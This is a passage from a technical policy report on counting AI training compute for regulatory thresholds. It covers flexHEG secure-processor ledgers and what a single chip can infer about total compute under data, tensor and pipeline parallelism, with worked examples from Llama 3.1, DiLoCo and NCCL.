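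The fastest network cards Petrie and Aarne discuss can carry 100 gigabytes a second, so sending the full 30-megabyte ledger takes about 0.3 milliseconds. But a chip may send many messages in each training step, and sending the ledger with a thousand of them would take 0.3 seconds, which is noticeable in a six-second step. Petrie and Aarne suggest that intermediate devices could summarise the counts for groups of chips. The ledger would then have to stop listing the chips in each group separately, to avoid counting anything twice.

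A ledger needs only one number per chip to compute the sum, so it is much smaller than a full history of the run. Petrie and Aarne estimate that describing all of a chip's calculations produces about 10 kilobytes of data a second. If 100,000 chips shared these descriptions, each chip would have to store another gigabyte every second.

Long messages are also a problem, because a chip may keep working while it sends one, which makes the count at the front of the message too low. Petrie and Aarne would add an allowance for this work to the count in advance and halt the message if the chip exceeded it. The allowances would not build up from step to step, because the receiving processor keeps the larger of the two counts instead of adding them.

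Even with a ledger, the secure processor measures only its own chip's work and learns about the rest from messages, as Chandy and Misra's theorem requires. People who favour outside counting can accept this, but they disagree with the flexHEG designers over whether those messages could ever be complete and reliable enough to make the total trustworthy.

### Stopping a run at the limit

Secure processors that hold the total could also enforce a limit on it. In the 2024 report, Petrie and colleagues describe a processor that works out the joint total before its chip combines results from other chips, and blocks the operation if the total would exceed the limit. Owners whom the authorities trust could receive licences for a higher limit.

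Suppose the limit is 10^26 operations. A developer trains a model on cluster A with 4 × 10^25 operations and copies it to cluster B. Each cluster then trains its copy with another 2 × 10^25 operations, and the developer wants to average the two copies. Each copy has taken 6 × 10^25 operations, but adding these figures would count the shared first stage twice and give 1.2 × 10^26, which is over the limit. The merged ledger has 6 × 10^25 operations for cluster A and 2 × 10^25 for cluster B. The total is 8 × 10^25, so the processors allow the averaging.

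If the two clusters had each started from random weights and performed 6 × 10^25 operations, their ledgers would share no entries, so the total would be 1.2 × 10^26 and the processors would block the operation.

A limit on the combined total avoids the main weakness of a fixed limit on each chip. The run stops at the same total whether 16,384 or 100,000 chips share the work, and nobody has to know the number of chips in advance.

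Petrie and colleagues also suggest exempting small clusters. The chips in each cluster would confirm that they all have the same list of members and that their combined speed is below a cap. They could exchange data with chips outside the cluster only very slowly. A cluster capped at 10^17 operations a second would take about 32 years to perform 10^26 operations, so there would be little need for a ledger.

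According to the 2024 report, enforcing rules on the chip "removes the need for any verification information to be shared with regulators". The chips would need regular firmware updates signed by a required number of authorised parties, but they would not have to send usage data back. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo from the same month, went further and said that the design would make central chip registries, location tracking and human inspections unnecessary.

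By 2025, the designers were more cautious. In the overview, Petrie and colleagues write that checking compliance entirely on the device "appears unlikely to be feasible", at least in early versions. Two of their reasons are largely unrelated to counting operations. A chip cannot detect malicious intent, and nobody can yet define many safety properties precisely enough for an automatic check.

Their other main reason does apply to a compute limit. Fully automatic enforcement would require almost complete trust in devices that had not yet been widely used. Someone would therefore have to inspect these devices occasionally, and inspectors need a list of who owns the chips and where they are. With a ledger, developers may not have to report how they use their chips, but they would probably still have to register them.

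### What the sum depends on

The sum is complete only if every chip that contributes to the model takes part in the scheme. If a chip without a secure processor sends gradients to one that has one, the gradients arrive without a receipt. The receiving processor can detect this, but it can't determine how much computation the gradients took. If a developer trains a model entirely on chips without secure processors, no ledger will exist for it.

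For this reason, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) says that an international body would need a registry of chip factories, relevant chips and large data centres.

Receipts for one model also don't cover the developer's other models. To prove that it has trained nothing above a threshold, a developer would have to account for all its computing. The 2025 overview suggests that the developer could present receipts for all the work in its data centres and show that they add up to the centres' full capacity. This calculation needs a complete list of the data centres, which has to come from outside the chips.

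Everyone who relies on the ledger must also be able to trust the signatures. Anyone who extracted a device's secret key could sign false counts, so the design includes an enclosure that erases the keys if someone opens it.

A faulty counter could also inflate the total. Because the processors always keep the larger number, a counter that jumped too high would spread its figure to every ledger in the run, and no later message would correct it. Faulty GPUs are common in large runs such as Meta's, so a practical version would need a way to correct these errors without letting operators lower the count at will.

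#### Computation hidden in the input data

Data brought into a training run from outside may itself have taken a great deal of computation to produce. Petrie and colleagues called this an open problem in 2024 but expected it to be solvable. It can arise even when a developer is completely open about its methods, as when Microsoft trained phi-4 partly on text written by GPT-4o. A chip cannot distinguish such text from any other text. A saved model that arrives without a receipt raises the same problem.

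Petrie and Aarne suggest two ways of dealing with outside data. In the first, the secure processor records a hash of the data, a short code that changes if anyone alters it. An auditor examines the data, perhaps by sampling it and checking the sources, and certifies that people produced it. The processors can then match the auditor's hash to the one in the ledger. With this method, part of the count again depends on an outside party.

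The second method is to delay a chip's use of new data. Suppose the chips stop at 10^26 operations and outside data has to wait three months. A developer who wanted to reach 10^27 operations could feed each finished model into a new run as if it were ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne estimate that this would take 10 restarts and at least 30 months. (Ten consecutive runs need only nine restarts, which makes 27 months.) The delay slows the growth of the uncounted total but doesn't measure it. It would also hold up developers who only wanted to train on recent text.

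Attaching receipts to generated text would close this gap but could make the total too high. A receipt covers everything that could have influenced a result, which for text written by a model includes the model's training as well as the generation of the text. The ledger of a small model trained on a few pages from a very large one would therefore include all of the large model's training compute, and could pass 10^26 operations after a few hours of training.

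The EU's AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic text, but that is a much smaller amount. Because the ledger's entries are separate, someone could leave out the ones that do not belong. The secure processors could do this automatically only if the rule-makers had specified which earlier work counts towards a model.

### How ready the parts are

Some parts of the design are in commercial use, while others have been proposed but not built. The table shows the state of each part in April 2025, as Petrie and Aarne describe it.

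| Part | What existed | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Signed records of the software and data loaded on a single server | Support for runs on many servers, and protection against skilled physical tampering |
| Encrypted links | Encryption between an Nvidia H100 and its host | Encryption of all traffic between chips in a large cluster |
| Secure processor | Network cards with programmable processors and built-in encryption | An open design that outsiders can audit |
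| Sealed enclosure | Four certified products for small cryptographic processors | A version for AI chips, which give off up to 1,200 watts of heat |
| Ledger | A written outline of the method | Tests on real training runs |

Aarne and Petrie warn against relying on existing commercial security features for international agreements. Manufacturers usually design these features for less serious threats and are under pressure to release new chips quickly, which leaves less time for testing.

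The 2024 flexHEG memo set a target of convincing prototypes by the end of 2025, and a team was already building a demonstration unit from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000. By April 2025, a prototype could monitor a chip's power consumption in fine detail. That would help to estimate one chip's work, but it is much less than a ledger shared by thousands of chips.

Petrie and Aarne outlined a development programme costing between $10 million and $100 million. They thought that deployment could follow within two to four years, between 2027 and 2029, if the new parts proved easy to fit to existing equipment.

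If the parts proved difficult to fit, chip designers would have to build them into new products. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the design changes would take one to four years, and that it would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the older chips to stop being useful for training the largest models. If a manufacturer had started in April 2025, the new chips would have taken over between the end of 2028 and early 2033. The New York and Illinois laws take effect before even the faster schedule is likely to produce much hardware, so regulators will at first have to rely on developers' own totals.

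## Data parallelism: does a chip's work show how many copies are training?

The simplest way to train one model on more chips is data parallelism, in which several copies of the model train on different data and combine their updates. A copy is one full set of the weights, held by one chip or split over a group of chips. In the basic version, all the copies do the same amount of work, so a chip with a reliable count of the copies could multiply one copy's work by that count to get the total, without any signed receipts.

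### One training step with several copies

All N copies start with the same weights. Each training step then has four parts:

1. The software cuts the batch of text into N equal parts and gives one to each copy.
2. Each copy calculates its own gradient from its part.
3. The copies carry out an all-reduce, a group communication that gives every chip the sum or average of the values they all hold.
4. Every copy applies the same average gradient to its weights, so the copies stay identical.

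Because the parts are equal in size, the average of the N gradients is the gradient of the whole batch, so the update is the same whether one copy processes the whole batch or 128 copies share it, apart from small rounding differences.

For example, suppose a weight is 10 and chip A calculates a gradient of 2 for it. One run has one other copy, with a gradient of 4, so the average is (2 + 4) / 2 = 3. Another run has three other copies, with gradients of 1, 4 and 5, so the average is (2 + 1 + 4 + 5) / 4 = 3. If the program subtracts a tenth of the average, the weight becomes 9.7 in both runs. The average does not show how many values went into it.

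A real model has billions of weights, so a chip could estimate the number of copies, N, by comparing its own gradients with the average across all copies over many steps. Gradients from small samples of text scatter around the value that a very large sample would give. Averaging N of them divides the scatter by the square root of N, so it falls to an eighth with 64 copies and to about an eleventh with 128. This method would take extra computation and would work only if all the copies trained on a similar mix of data. The estimate would probably be too rough to show whether a run was just above or below a threshold.

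The division is a more direct clue. If the all-reduce gives chip A the sum 12 and its program divides by 4 to get the average, 3, then the chip's instructions contain the number of copies, but the host supplied that number.

### What the messages show

The messages that make up an all-reduce might also depend on the number of copies. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying NCCL*, analysed the NVIDIA Collective Communication Library (NCCL), which many GPU clusters use for these exchanges. In their tests, ring all-reduce was the fastest method for large messages.

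With four chips in the ring, each chip cuts its gradient data into four segments. It sends one segment to the next chip, which adds its own values and passes the result on. After each chip has sent three times, it holds the complete sum for one segment. The chips then pass the finished segments around the ring unchanged, which takes three more sends each.

In a ring of N chips, each chip sends 2(N − 1) messages, each containing 1/N of the gradient data. In total, it sends 2(N − 1)/N times the size of that data.

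| Copies (N) | Sends per chip | Amount sent, relative to the gradient data |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.000 |
| 8 | 14 | 1.750 |
| 64 | 126 | 1.969 |
| 128 | 254 | 1.984 |
| 1,024 | 2,046 | 1.998 |

The amount of data is a poor clue to the number of copies, because it differs by only 0.8% between 64 and 128 copies. Sending each gradient value in 16 bits instead of 32 makes a much bigger difference, halving the traffic whatever the number of copies.

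One run of the procedure takes about twice as many sends with 128 copies as with 64, but it's hard to infer the number of copies from this. A large model's gradients don't fit into NCCL's buffers all at once, so NCCL repeats the procedure in many loops. If each send carries a fixed amount of data, a larger ring handles more data per loop and needs fewer loops, so the total number of sends stays almost the same.

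The order of operations within a loop still depends on N. As Hu and colleagues describe it, a chip first receives N − 1 segments and adds its own values to each, then receives N − 1 more that it only copies. A counter that distinguished adding from copying would therefore show the size of the ring.

A chip's work does not necessarily show how many copies are training. Some systems first add up the gradients within a server or site and then exchange only the sums. Each member of the ring that exchanges these sums represents several copies, so a chip can count the members correctly without detecting how many copies there are.

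NCCL can also arrange the chips in a tree, which Hu and colleagues found faster for small messages. A chip in the middle of the tree receives values from the chips below it, adds its own, sends the sum up, and later passes the final result back down. It does this once per loop whether the tree has 16 chips or 16,000. Doubling the number of servers adds about one level to the tree, which means one more hop in each direction. Hu and colleagues give 6 microseconds per hop for large transfers, so the exchange takes roughly 12 microseconds longer. Ordinary delays in a six-second training step would hide that difference.

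In some clusters, the network switches add up the chips' values. NVIDIA describes this for its GB300 racks, in which 72 GPUs share a fast network and "reductions can run inside the switch as the data flows through". Hu and colleagues mention similar technology for the network between servers but don't analyse it because it needs special hardware. With this method, a chip can send its values once and receive the sum once, so its traffic need not depend on the number of copies.

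NCCL normally chooses between these methods automatically, based on message size and cluster layout. The same training run could therefore expose the group size on one cluster but not on another.

### Who supplies the group size

A chip doesn't have to work out the group size from its messages, because its program needs the number beforehand to run the ring.

NVIDIA's *Creating a Communicator*, a page of the NCCL documentation, explains where the number comes from. A communicator is the library's term for a group of chips that exchange data. One process creates an identifier for the group, and the training program sends it to the others through the host computers. Each process then calls a setup function with the identifier, the group size n and its own rank, a number from 0 to n − 1. AMD's *Communicator Creation and Management Functions* lists the same inputs for that company's library.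 In both libraries, the calling program supplies the group size.

The host must supply the right number of chips for the training to work. NVIDIA notes that the setup function synchronises each process with the other members of the group. If the number were too large, the chips would wait for members that did not exist, and if it were too small, some chips would have no valid rank. The library also doesn't support giving one chip two ranks in the same group. In an openly run training run, the setting is therefore a reliable count of the chips in that group.

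A chip that can read its group size has some evidence about the total, but that number covers only one group, and the chips in a large run usually belong to several. NCCL has one function for splitting a group and another for removing members, for example after a hardware failure. If a chip in a group of 128 fails, the program can set up a new group of 127 and renumber the ranks. The new size leaves out the failed chip, although that chip's earlier work is still part of the model.

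### Clues from the batch and the optimiser

A chip could also try to infer the number of copies, N, from the size of its own share of the work. If the whole batch contains B sequences of text and each copy receives b of them, then N = B / b. The chip can measure b but not B, which is a property of the whole run.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B shows the difficulty. The Llama paper lists these configurations:

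| Chips | Copies | Sequences per copy | Tokens per sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 64 | 32 | 8,192 |
| 16,384 | 128 | 16 | 8,192 |
| 16,384 | 8 | 16 | 131,072 |

All three configurations process about 16.8 million tokens per step. Between the first and the second, the number of copies doubles and each copy's share falls from 32 sequences to 16. A chip could detect the smaller share, but the share would also have fallen to 16 if Meta had kept 64 copies and halved the whole batch. Meta did change the size of the whole batch during the run, starting at about 4 million tokens per step and doubling it twice.

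In the third configuration, used for very long texts, each copy again receives 16 sequences, but there are only eight copies. Each copy runs on 2,048 chips instead of 128.

Some developers fix each copy's share of the batch and let the total batch size vary. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained over the internet by volunteers, each using at least eight GPUs. Each participant processed 192 sequences per step, however many others took part, so its share contained no information about the number of copies.

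The optimiser state has the same problem. The optimiser is the part of the training program that turns gradients into changes to the weights. The common Adam method stores two running averages for each weight, which take up about 3.2 terabytes for 405 billion weights at 4 bytes per number. Storing all of this in every copy would waste memory, so developers often divide it among the chips, which is called sharding.

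If the 3.2 terabytes are spread evenly over 16,384 chips, each chip stores about 198 megabytes. A chip would store the same amount if it were one of 8,192 chips training a model half the size. Distinguishing these cases requires the size of the whole model. The host could supply that figure, but it could just as well supply the number of copies.

Developers can also move some of the optimiser state off the GPUs. In *Kimi K2* (2025), the Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI reports that its system can train the model on any number of servers that is a multiple of 32. Each copy takes up 32 servers, or 256 GPUs, so more servers mean more copies. In large runs, the system spreads the optimiser state across so many GPUs that each one's share is negligible. In small runs, it moves some of that state into the host computers' memory. Either way, each GPU stores about 30 gigabytes of weights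 and training state, so its memory use is weak evidence of how many copies there are.

In the Covenant run, each participant divided the optimiser state among its own GPUs. A participant with eight GPUs stored an eighth of the state on each, whether it trained alone or with 19 others.

### Copies at different sites

Ordinary data parallelism combines gradients at every step, which requires fast connections. For training across distant sites, Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication. Each site has its own copy of the model, and the sites combine their work only occasionally:

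1. All the sites start a round with the same weights.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for a fixed number of steps, without contacting the others.
3. The sites average the changes they have made to the weights.
4. A second optimiser applies the average to the weights from the start of the round, and all the sites continue from the result.

According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), DiLoCo's developers left 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of performance. At six seconds per step, a site would work for 50 minutes before receiving anything from the others. During that time, its chips would exchange gradients only with each other, and the group size in their software might count only the chips at that site.

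The average that arrives at the end of the round doesn't show how many sites contributed to it or how many steps each site took. If one site lowers a weight by 1.0 and another lowers it by 1.4, the average decrease is 1.2. Ten sites could produce the same average, and each could have taken 50 steps or 500.

Combining updates less often can also increase a run's total compute. Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight with DiLoCo lowers performance as much as dividing the training compute by 1.5. A developer who wanted equal performance would therefore have to perform more operations, and the weights alone wouldn't show this.

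#### Training that doesn't wait for every site

In the original DiLoCo, every site has to finish a round before the next can begin. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) removes this requirement. The chips form separate groups called learners, each with its own copy of the model. A central program, the syncer, collects parts of the weights from whichever learners are available, merges them and sends the result back. The syncer can continue with only one learner, and learners can join or leave during the run.

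The learners may do unequal amounts of work. In a test with two generations of Google's TPUs, the slowest learners were 18% slower than the fastest. Multiplying one chip's operations by the number of learners would give the wrong total, even if the chip had an accurate count of the learners.

The syncer has to account for these differences, so each learner regularly reports how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed since its last update. The syncer gives more weight to learners that have processed more. It could also use the token counts to estimate the run's total compute. The syncer runs on ordinary processors rather than AI chips, which is consistent with the view that the total should be tracked outside the chip.

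The same system also supports the opposite view. Each learner keeps a vector clock, the kind of list that Petrie and Aarne's ledger is modelled on. The clock records the learner's own step number and the latest step number it has received for each of the others, and the learner attaches this list to its messages. The Google team uses the clocks to save consistent checkpoints and to replay a run exactly. The clocks count steps rather than operations, and have one entry per learner rather than per chip. Still, they show that such records can be sent with training data, at least between a small number of groups.

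#### The largest runs across several sites

Google has used this method across physically separate sites. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports training a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The technical paper's figures for very large clusters, with up to 2.4 million chips, come from simulations, while the physical experiments used on the order of a thousand chips.

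Covenant-72B is one of the largest documented models that volunteers have trained over the internet. Training its 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens took roughly 4.8 × 10^23 operations, which is about a twentieth of the European threshold and less than a two-hundredth of the American ones. 0G Labs (2026), a company in the same field, disputes that Covenant's model is the largest. In a press release, it claims to have trained a model with 107 billion weights in July 2025, but this claim is about the number of weights, not the amount of compute.

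In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs completed over the internet had used about a thousand times less compute than the leading models. It estimated that the compute used in such runs was growing about 20-fold a year, but thought they were unlikely to catch up with the leading models this decade.

Large companies can connect their own data centres with fast cables. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model across several data centres, though it is unclear how many. Epoch AI places the largest version, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, among models trained with around 2 × 10^25 operations, above the European threshold. So multi-site training already matters for the law, even if volunteer projects remain small.

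More training runs may be spread across sites. Google, Cisco and Marvell are developing networks to join buildings, campuses and regions because single sites are running short of power and space, according to Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI outlines a run across a dozen sites but expects developers to enlarge individual data centres first.

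### From the size of a group to the total of a run

A chip with a reliable count of the chips in its group could keep a running total of the group's compute. At each step, it would multiply its own operations by the current count and add the result to the total.

Suppose Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 8,192 chips for the first half of its tokens and on 16,384 for the second half. (The real division may have been different.) Each half would take 1.9 × 10^25 operations. A chip that worked throughout would perform about 2.3 × 10^21 operations in the first half and 1.2 × 10^21 in the second. Multiplying its final count by the final number of chips would give about 5.7 × 10^25, which is 50% too high. The running total would give the correct 3.8 × 10^25.

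A chip that joined at the halfway point would get only 1.9 × 10^25, because its record doesn't include the first half. It would need the earlier total from another chip or the host.

A run with volunteers may have hardly any participants who stay throughout. The Covenant run combined the work of 16.9 participants per round on average and at most 20, but at least 70 took part over the whole run. *Agora* (2026), a paper from the company Pluralis Research, reports that 330 computers contributed to a 40-day run, with computers joining and leaving throughout. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a study of how such methods affect regulation, DiLoCo-style training also works when only some of the copies can average their weights at once. A single exchange may therefore include only some of the copies that are training.

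The participants in the Covenant run could count the others in each round. A validator, a program outside the participants' training systems, chose the best updates and announced whose they were. Every participant then downloaded these updates individually rather than as a finished average, which would have hidden their number.

On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, but the validator used only 16.9 of these updates in the model. If the rejected participants did as much computation as the accepted ones, the whole group performed about 44% more operations than the number of accepted updates suggests. A ledger that counts only the updates used in the model would omit the rejected work, while an inspector who added up all the chips' activity would include it. The ledger's keeper and the inspector would have to agree on which total the law means before comparing their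 figures.

The number of copies can also change during a run without changing the total compute. In one experiment, the Decoupled DiLoCo Team trained a 2-billion-weight model on 128 billion tokens, using four learners throughout and up to 12 more for part of the run. The run with the most extra learners used the same total compute as the run with only four, but took 62% as long. A chip in one of the four permanent learners would have performed only about 62% as many operations, because the extra learners did part of its work.

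Training software often contains a correct group size, and some of it already passes along counts of steps and tokens, which supports having the chips do the counting. Those who favour an outside count can point out that the group size comes from the host, and that a chip cannot reconstruct work done before it joined or at sites whose counts it never receives. To turn group sizes into a total for the whole run, the chips would need a record that is kept through every change of group.

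## Tensor and pipeline parallelism: does a part of the model show the size of the whole?

Data parallelism requires at least one full copy of the model, but the largest models don't fit in a single chip's memory, so developers divide each copy among a group of chips. In tensor parallelism, several chips split the matrices inside each layer. In pipeline parallelism, different chips hold successive layers, and each passes its results to the next. Large runs often use both.

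The rule of thumb for total compute requires the number of weights in the whole model. A chip can count the weights in its own part, so it could calculate that number if it could determine what fraction of the model its part was.

### Why one chip is not enough

At 2 bytes each, the 405 billion weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes. AMD's MI355X, a current AI chip, has 288 gigabytes of memory, according to *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026), so storing the weights takes three chips. The paper also simulates a version compressed to 4 bits per weight, which takes up about 203 gigabytes and would fit on one chip, but that version is for answering users' requests, not for training.

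Training needs much more memory. For each weight, the chips also store a gradient, which took 4 bytes in Meta's run, and the Adam optimiser's two running averages, at 4 bytes each. Including the weight itself, that makes 14 bytes per weight, or about 5.7 terabytes, which would fill about 20 MI355X chips. The chips also need room for activations, the intermediate outputs of the layers.

Memory limits set only the minimum number of chips needed to hold a copy of the model. Developers can spread a copy over more chips to speed up training, so a chip's memory capacity doesn't show how many others share the copy with it.

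### Splitting a matrix between two chips

The standard way to split a layer comes from *Megatron-LM*, a 2019 NVIDIA paper by Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues. Most of the work in a layer is multiplying each token's numbers by matrices of weights. One part of the layer multiplies these numbers by one matrix, applies a simple function to each result, and multiplies the results by a second matrix.

Suppose a token's numbers are (1, 2). The first matrix has the rows (3, 4) and (1, −1), and the second has the rows (2, 1) and (3, 4). The function replaces negative numbers with zero (Megatron-LM uses a smoother one). A single chip would first calculate 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5 and 1 × 4 + 2 × (−1) = 2. The function leaves both numbers unchanged, and multiplying them by the second matrix gives 5 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 16 and 5 × 1 + 2 × 4 = 13.

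Two chips can share this work as follows:

1. They split the first matrix by columns. Chip A holds the column (3, 1) and chip B the column (4, −1). Both receive the full input (1, 2), from which chip A calculates 5 and chip B calculates 2.
2. Each chip applies the function to its own number.
3. They split the second matrix by rows. Chip A multiplies its 5 by the row (2, 1) and gets (10, 5). Chip B multiplies its 2 by the row (3, 4) and gets (6, 8).
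4. An all-reduce adds the two results, and both chips receive (16, 13).

Splitting by columns first avoids an exchange between the chips. If they split the first matrix by rows instead, chip A would get (3, 4) and chip B would get (2, −2), and they would have to add these before applying the function. Otherwise, the function would turn chip B's −2 into zero and the sum would be (5, 4) instead of (5, 2).

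Shoeybi and colleagues similarly split the attention part of the layer, which relates the tokens to one another. Each layer then needs two all-reduces in the forward pass and two more in the backward pass, when the chips calculate the gradients.

#### What the slice shows

Chip A receives the token's full set of numbers, so it can detect the layer's width, which is two in the example. It can learn less about the other chips from the sum. Subtracting its own (10, 5) from the sum of (16, 13) leaves (6, 8), which could come from one other chip or from seven.

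The number of weights on a chip doesn't show the size of the whole model either. In Shoeybi and colleagues' tests, each chip held about 1 billion weights whether it belonged to a group of two, four or eight, but the whole models had about 2, 4 and 8 billion weights.

The shape of the slice is a better clue. In many models, one of the attention matrices is square. If a layer is 2,048 numbers wide and the chip holds a 2,048 by 256 slice of that matrix, there must be eight slices.

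Other matrices are less helpful because their proportions vary between models. For example, *GPipe* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) tests some models in which the inner part of the layer is 4 times as wide as the layer itself and others in which it is 16 times as wide.

Tensor parallelism also needs very fast connections, so the chips that share a layer usually sit in the same server, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. In a cluster like Meta's, that limits the group to eight chips. A chip that couldn't work out the size of its tensor group would therefore underestimate the model's size by at most a factor of eight, whereas the other ways of dividing a run can lead to much larger underestimates.

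### Passing work from stage to stage

GPipe, a software library from Google, introduced the basic form of pipeline parallelism. It divides the model's layers into consecutive groups called stages and places each stage on its own chip. Each stage has to wait for the one before it to finish, so if the whole batch went through at once, only one chip would work at a time. With 16 stages, each chip would be idle about 94% of the time.

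Huang and colleagues reduced this waste by cutting the batch into smaller pieces, called micro-batches. While the second stage works on one micro-batch, the first can start on the next. With three stages and four micro-batches, the forward pass looks like this (the numbers are micro-batches and the dashes are idle time):

| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 | Slot 5 | Slot 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
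| Stage 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | – | – |
| Stage 2 | – | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | – |
| Stage 3 | – | – | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Each stage works for four of the six slots. In general, p stages need m + p − 1 slots to process m micro-batches, and each stage is idle for p − 1 of them:

idle share = (p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

The gradients then travel back through the stages in the opposite direction, with the same share of idle time.

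With 32 micro-batches, the formula predicts that going from two stages to eight makes training 3.4 times as fast, rather than 4 times. This is close to the factor of 3.5 that Huang and colleagues measured for a Transformer, the type of model behind today's language models.

Each stage adds up its gradients over all the micro-batches and updates its weights only at the end of the batch. The update is therefore the same for any number of stages, so the changes to a chip's weights don't show how the developer divided the model.

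### What a middle stage can observe

A chip in a middle stage receives activations from the previous stage, runs them through its own layers, and sends new activations to the next stage. During the backward pass, it receives gradients from the next stage and sends gradients to the previous one.

A middle pipeline stage never handles the training text. In the Llama run, the first stage turned tokens into numbers, and the last stage made the predictions and measured the errors. O'Gara and colleagues list this as an open problem for verifying training data, because "only subsets of GPUs interact with input data". It matters less for counting operations, because a middle stage receives a separate set of numbers for each token and can count the tokens without the text.

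| Quantity | Can a chip in a middle stage observe it? |
|---|---|
| Width of the layers | Yes, from the activations it receives |
| Number of layers in its own stage | Yes |
| Tokens its copy of the model has processed | Yes, while it takes part |
| Number of chips sharing each layer | Often, from the shape of its slices |
| Number of stages | Not from the calculations, but sometimes from their order or timing |
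| Number of layers in other stages | No |
| Number of copies of the model | Not reliably |

### Two models with the same middle stage

Suppose a developer trains two models on 20 trillion tokens each. Their layers have the same width, with about 800 million weights per layer. The smaller model has 64 layers split into 8 stages, and the larger has 128 layers split into 16.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
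|---|---|---|
| Layers in the fifth stage | 8 | 8 |
| Operations in the fifth stage | 7.7 × 10^23 | 7.7 × 10^23 |
| Weights in the whole model | 51 billion | 102 billion |
| Total operations | 6.1 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 |

In both models, the fifth stage receives the same amount of data per token, multiplies it by matrices of the same size, and sends on the same amount. The numbers differ, but nothing in the calculation shows how many layers come before or after the stage. Only the larger model exceeds the European threshold of 10^25 operations.

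Real software produces the same pattern. When Huang and colleagues tested how large a model GPipe could fit on Google's TPUs, they added layers without changing their width:

| Chips | Layers in the model | Weights | Layers per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 0.8 billion | 13 |
| 8 | 103 | 5.3 billion | about 13 |
| 32 | 415 | 21.0 billion | about 13 |
| 128 | 1,663 | 83.9 billion | about 13 |

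Each chip held about 13 layers, whether it had the whole model or less than a hundredth of it.

#### Clues from the order and timing of the work

The example shows that the calculations can have the same shape, but a chip's local view also includes when it does them. If a run uses the basic schedule, all stages take equally long, and nothing else causes delays, a chip can work out the number of stages:

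number of stages = 1 + micro-batches × (idle time / working time)

With 32 micro-batches, a chip in the smaller model would be idle for 7 slots per 32 slots of work, which implies 8 pipeline stages. A chip in the larger model would be idle for 15 slots, which implies 16 stages.

Chips also wait for other reasons. Meta's engineers found that a single slow GPU could hold up thousands of others, and that the delay often looked like slow communication. Developers also use schedules that reduce idle time. In the Llama run, each chip held several separate groups of layers instead of one continuous block. Using two groups per chip halves the ratio of idle time to working time, so any estimate based on a chip's idle time would have to account for the schedule.

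A common alternative to GPipe's schedule gives a clearer clue. *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (2023) describes a schedule in which micro-batches first move forward until one reaches the last stage, and then each stage alternates between forward and backward work. The fifth of 8 stages would process 4 micro-batches before its first backward calculation, and the fifth of 16 would process 12. A chip that counted these micro-batches could tell how many stages came after it.

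The starting weights may also give a clue to the number of layers. Shoeybi and colleagues divided some of the random starting weights by the square root of twice the number of layers, so these weights were smaller in deeper models. Their typical size would be about 0.0018 in a model with 64 layers and 0.00125 in one with 128. A chip with millions of them could easily measure the difference, but it would need to know that the developer had used this formula and to measure the weights before training changed them.

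A chip that has the number of stages can estimate the size of the model quite well, because developers try to make the stages equal. *Breadth-First Pipeline Parallelism* (2022) recommends stages of identical or nearly identical size, so that they take about the same time. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers spread over 16 pipeline positions, with 7 layers in the first and last positions and 8 in each of the others. A chip with 8 layers could multiply by 16 to estimate 128 layers, an error of less than 2%.

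With the ledger that Petrie and Aarne propose, a chip would not have to infer the size of the whole model from its own part. A middle stage would receive entries for the earlier stages with its first activations, and entries for the later stages with its first gradients. It would therefore have an entry for every stage before the end of the first training step. Pipeline parallelism is a serious obstacle for a chip that has only its own calculations, but not for chips that exchange receipts.

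### How the methods fit together in Llama 3

Meta split each copy of Llama 3.1 405B using both tensor and pipeline parallelism. Eight chips shared each layer, and 16 such groups formed a pipeline, so one copy used 8 × 16 = 128 chips. With 128 copies, the run used 16,384 chips. Each chip worked with about 3.2 billion of the 405 billion weights.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* uses a 16-GPU example to show how a chip's position determines which chips it exchanges data with. GPU 0 shares its layers with GPU 1, passes activations to GPU 4, and combines gradients with GPU 8, which holds the same part of another copy of the model. These exchanges take place in separate groups, each with its own size. A chip would have to multiply all the group sizes to get the number of chips in the run.

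GPU 0's remaining partner, GPU 2, belongs to a fourth kind of group, used for context parallelism, which divides each text among several chips. Meta used this method to train on very long texts. Its longest sequences had 131,072 tokens, and 16 chips shared each of them, so one copy of the model used 8 × 16 × 16 = 2,048 chips. Each chip processed 8,192 tokens per sequence, the same number as in the ordinary configuration. The full length was still detectable from a single chip, because each chip collected some data about all the tokens in the sequence.

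Suppose data on one chip in the ordinary configuration is enough to establish that 128 chips share its copy of the model. Multiplying the chip's own 2.3 × 10^21 operations by 128 gives about 3 × 10^23 for the copy. The run has 128 copies, so its total is 128 times larger, or 3.8 × 10^25. An estimate of training compute based only on the size of the model would therefore be far too low.

#### What one shard tells an inspector

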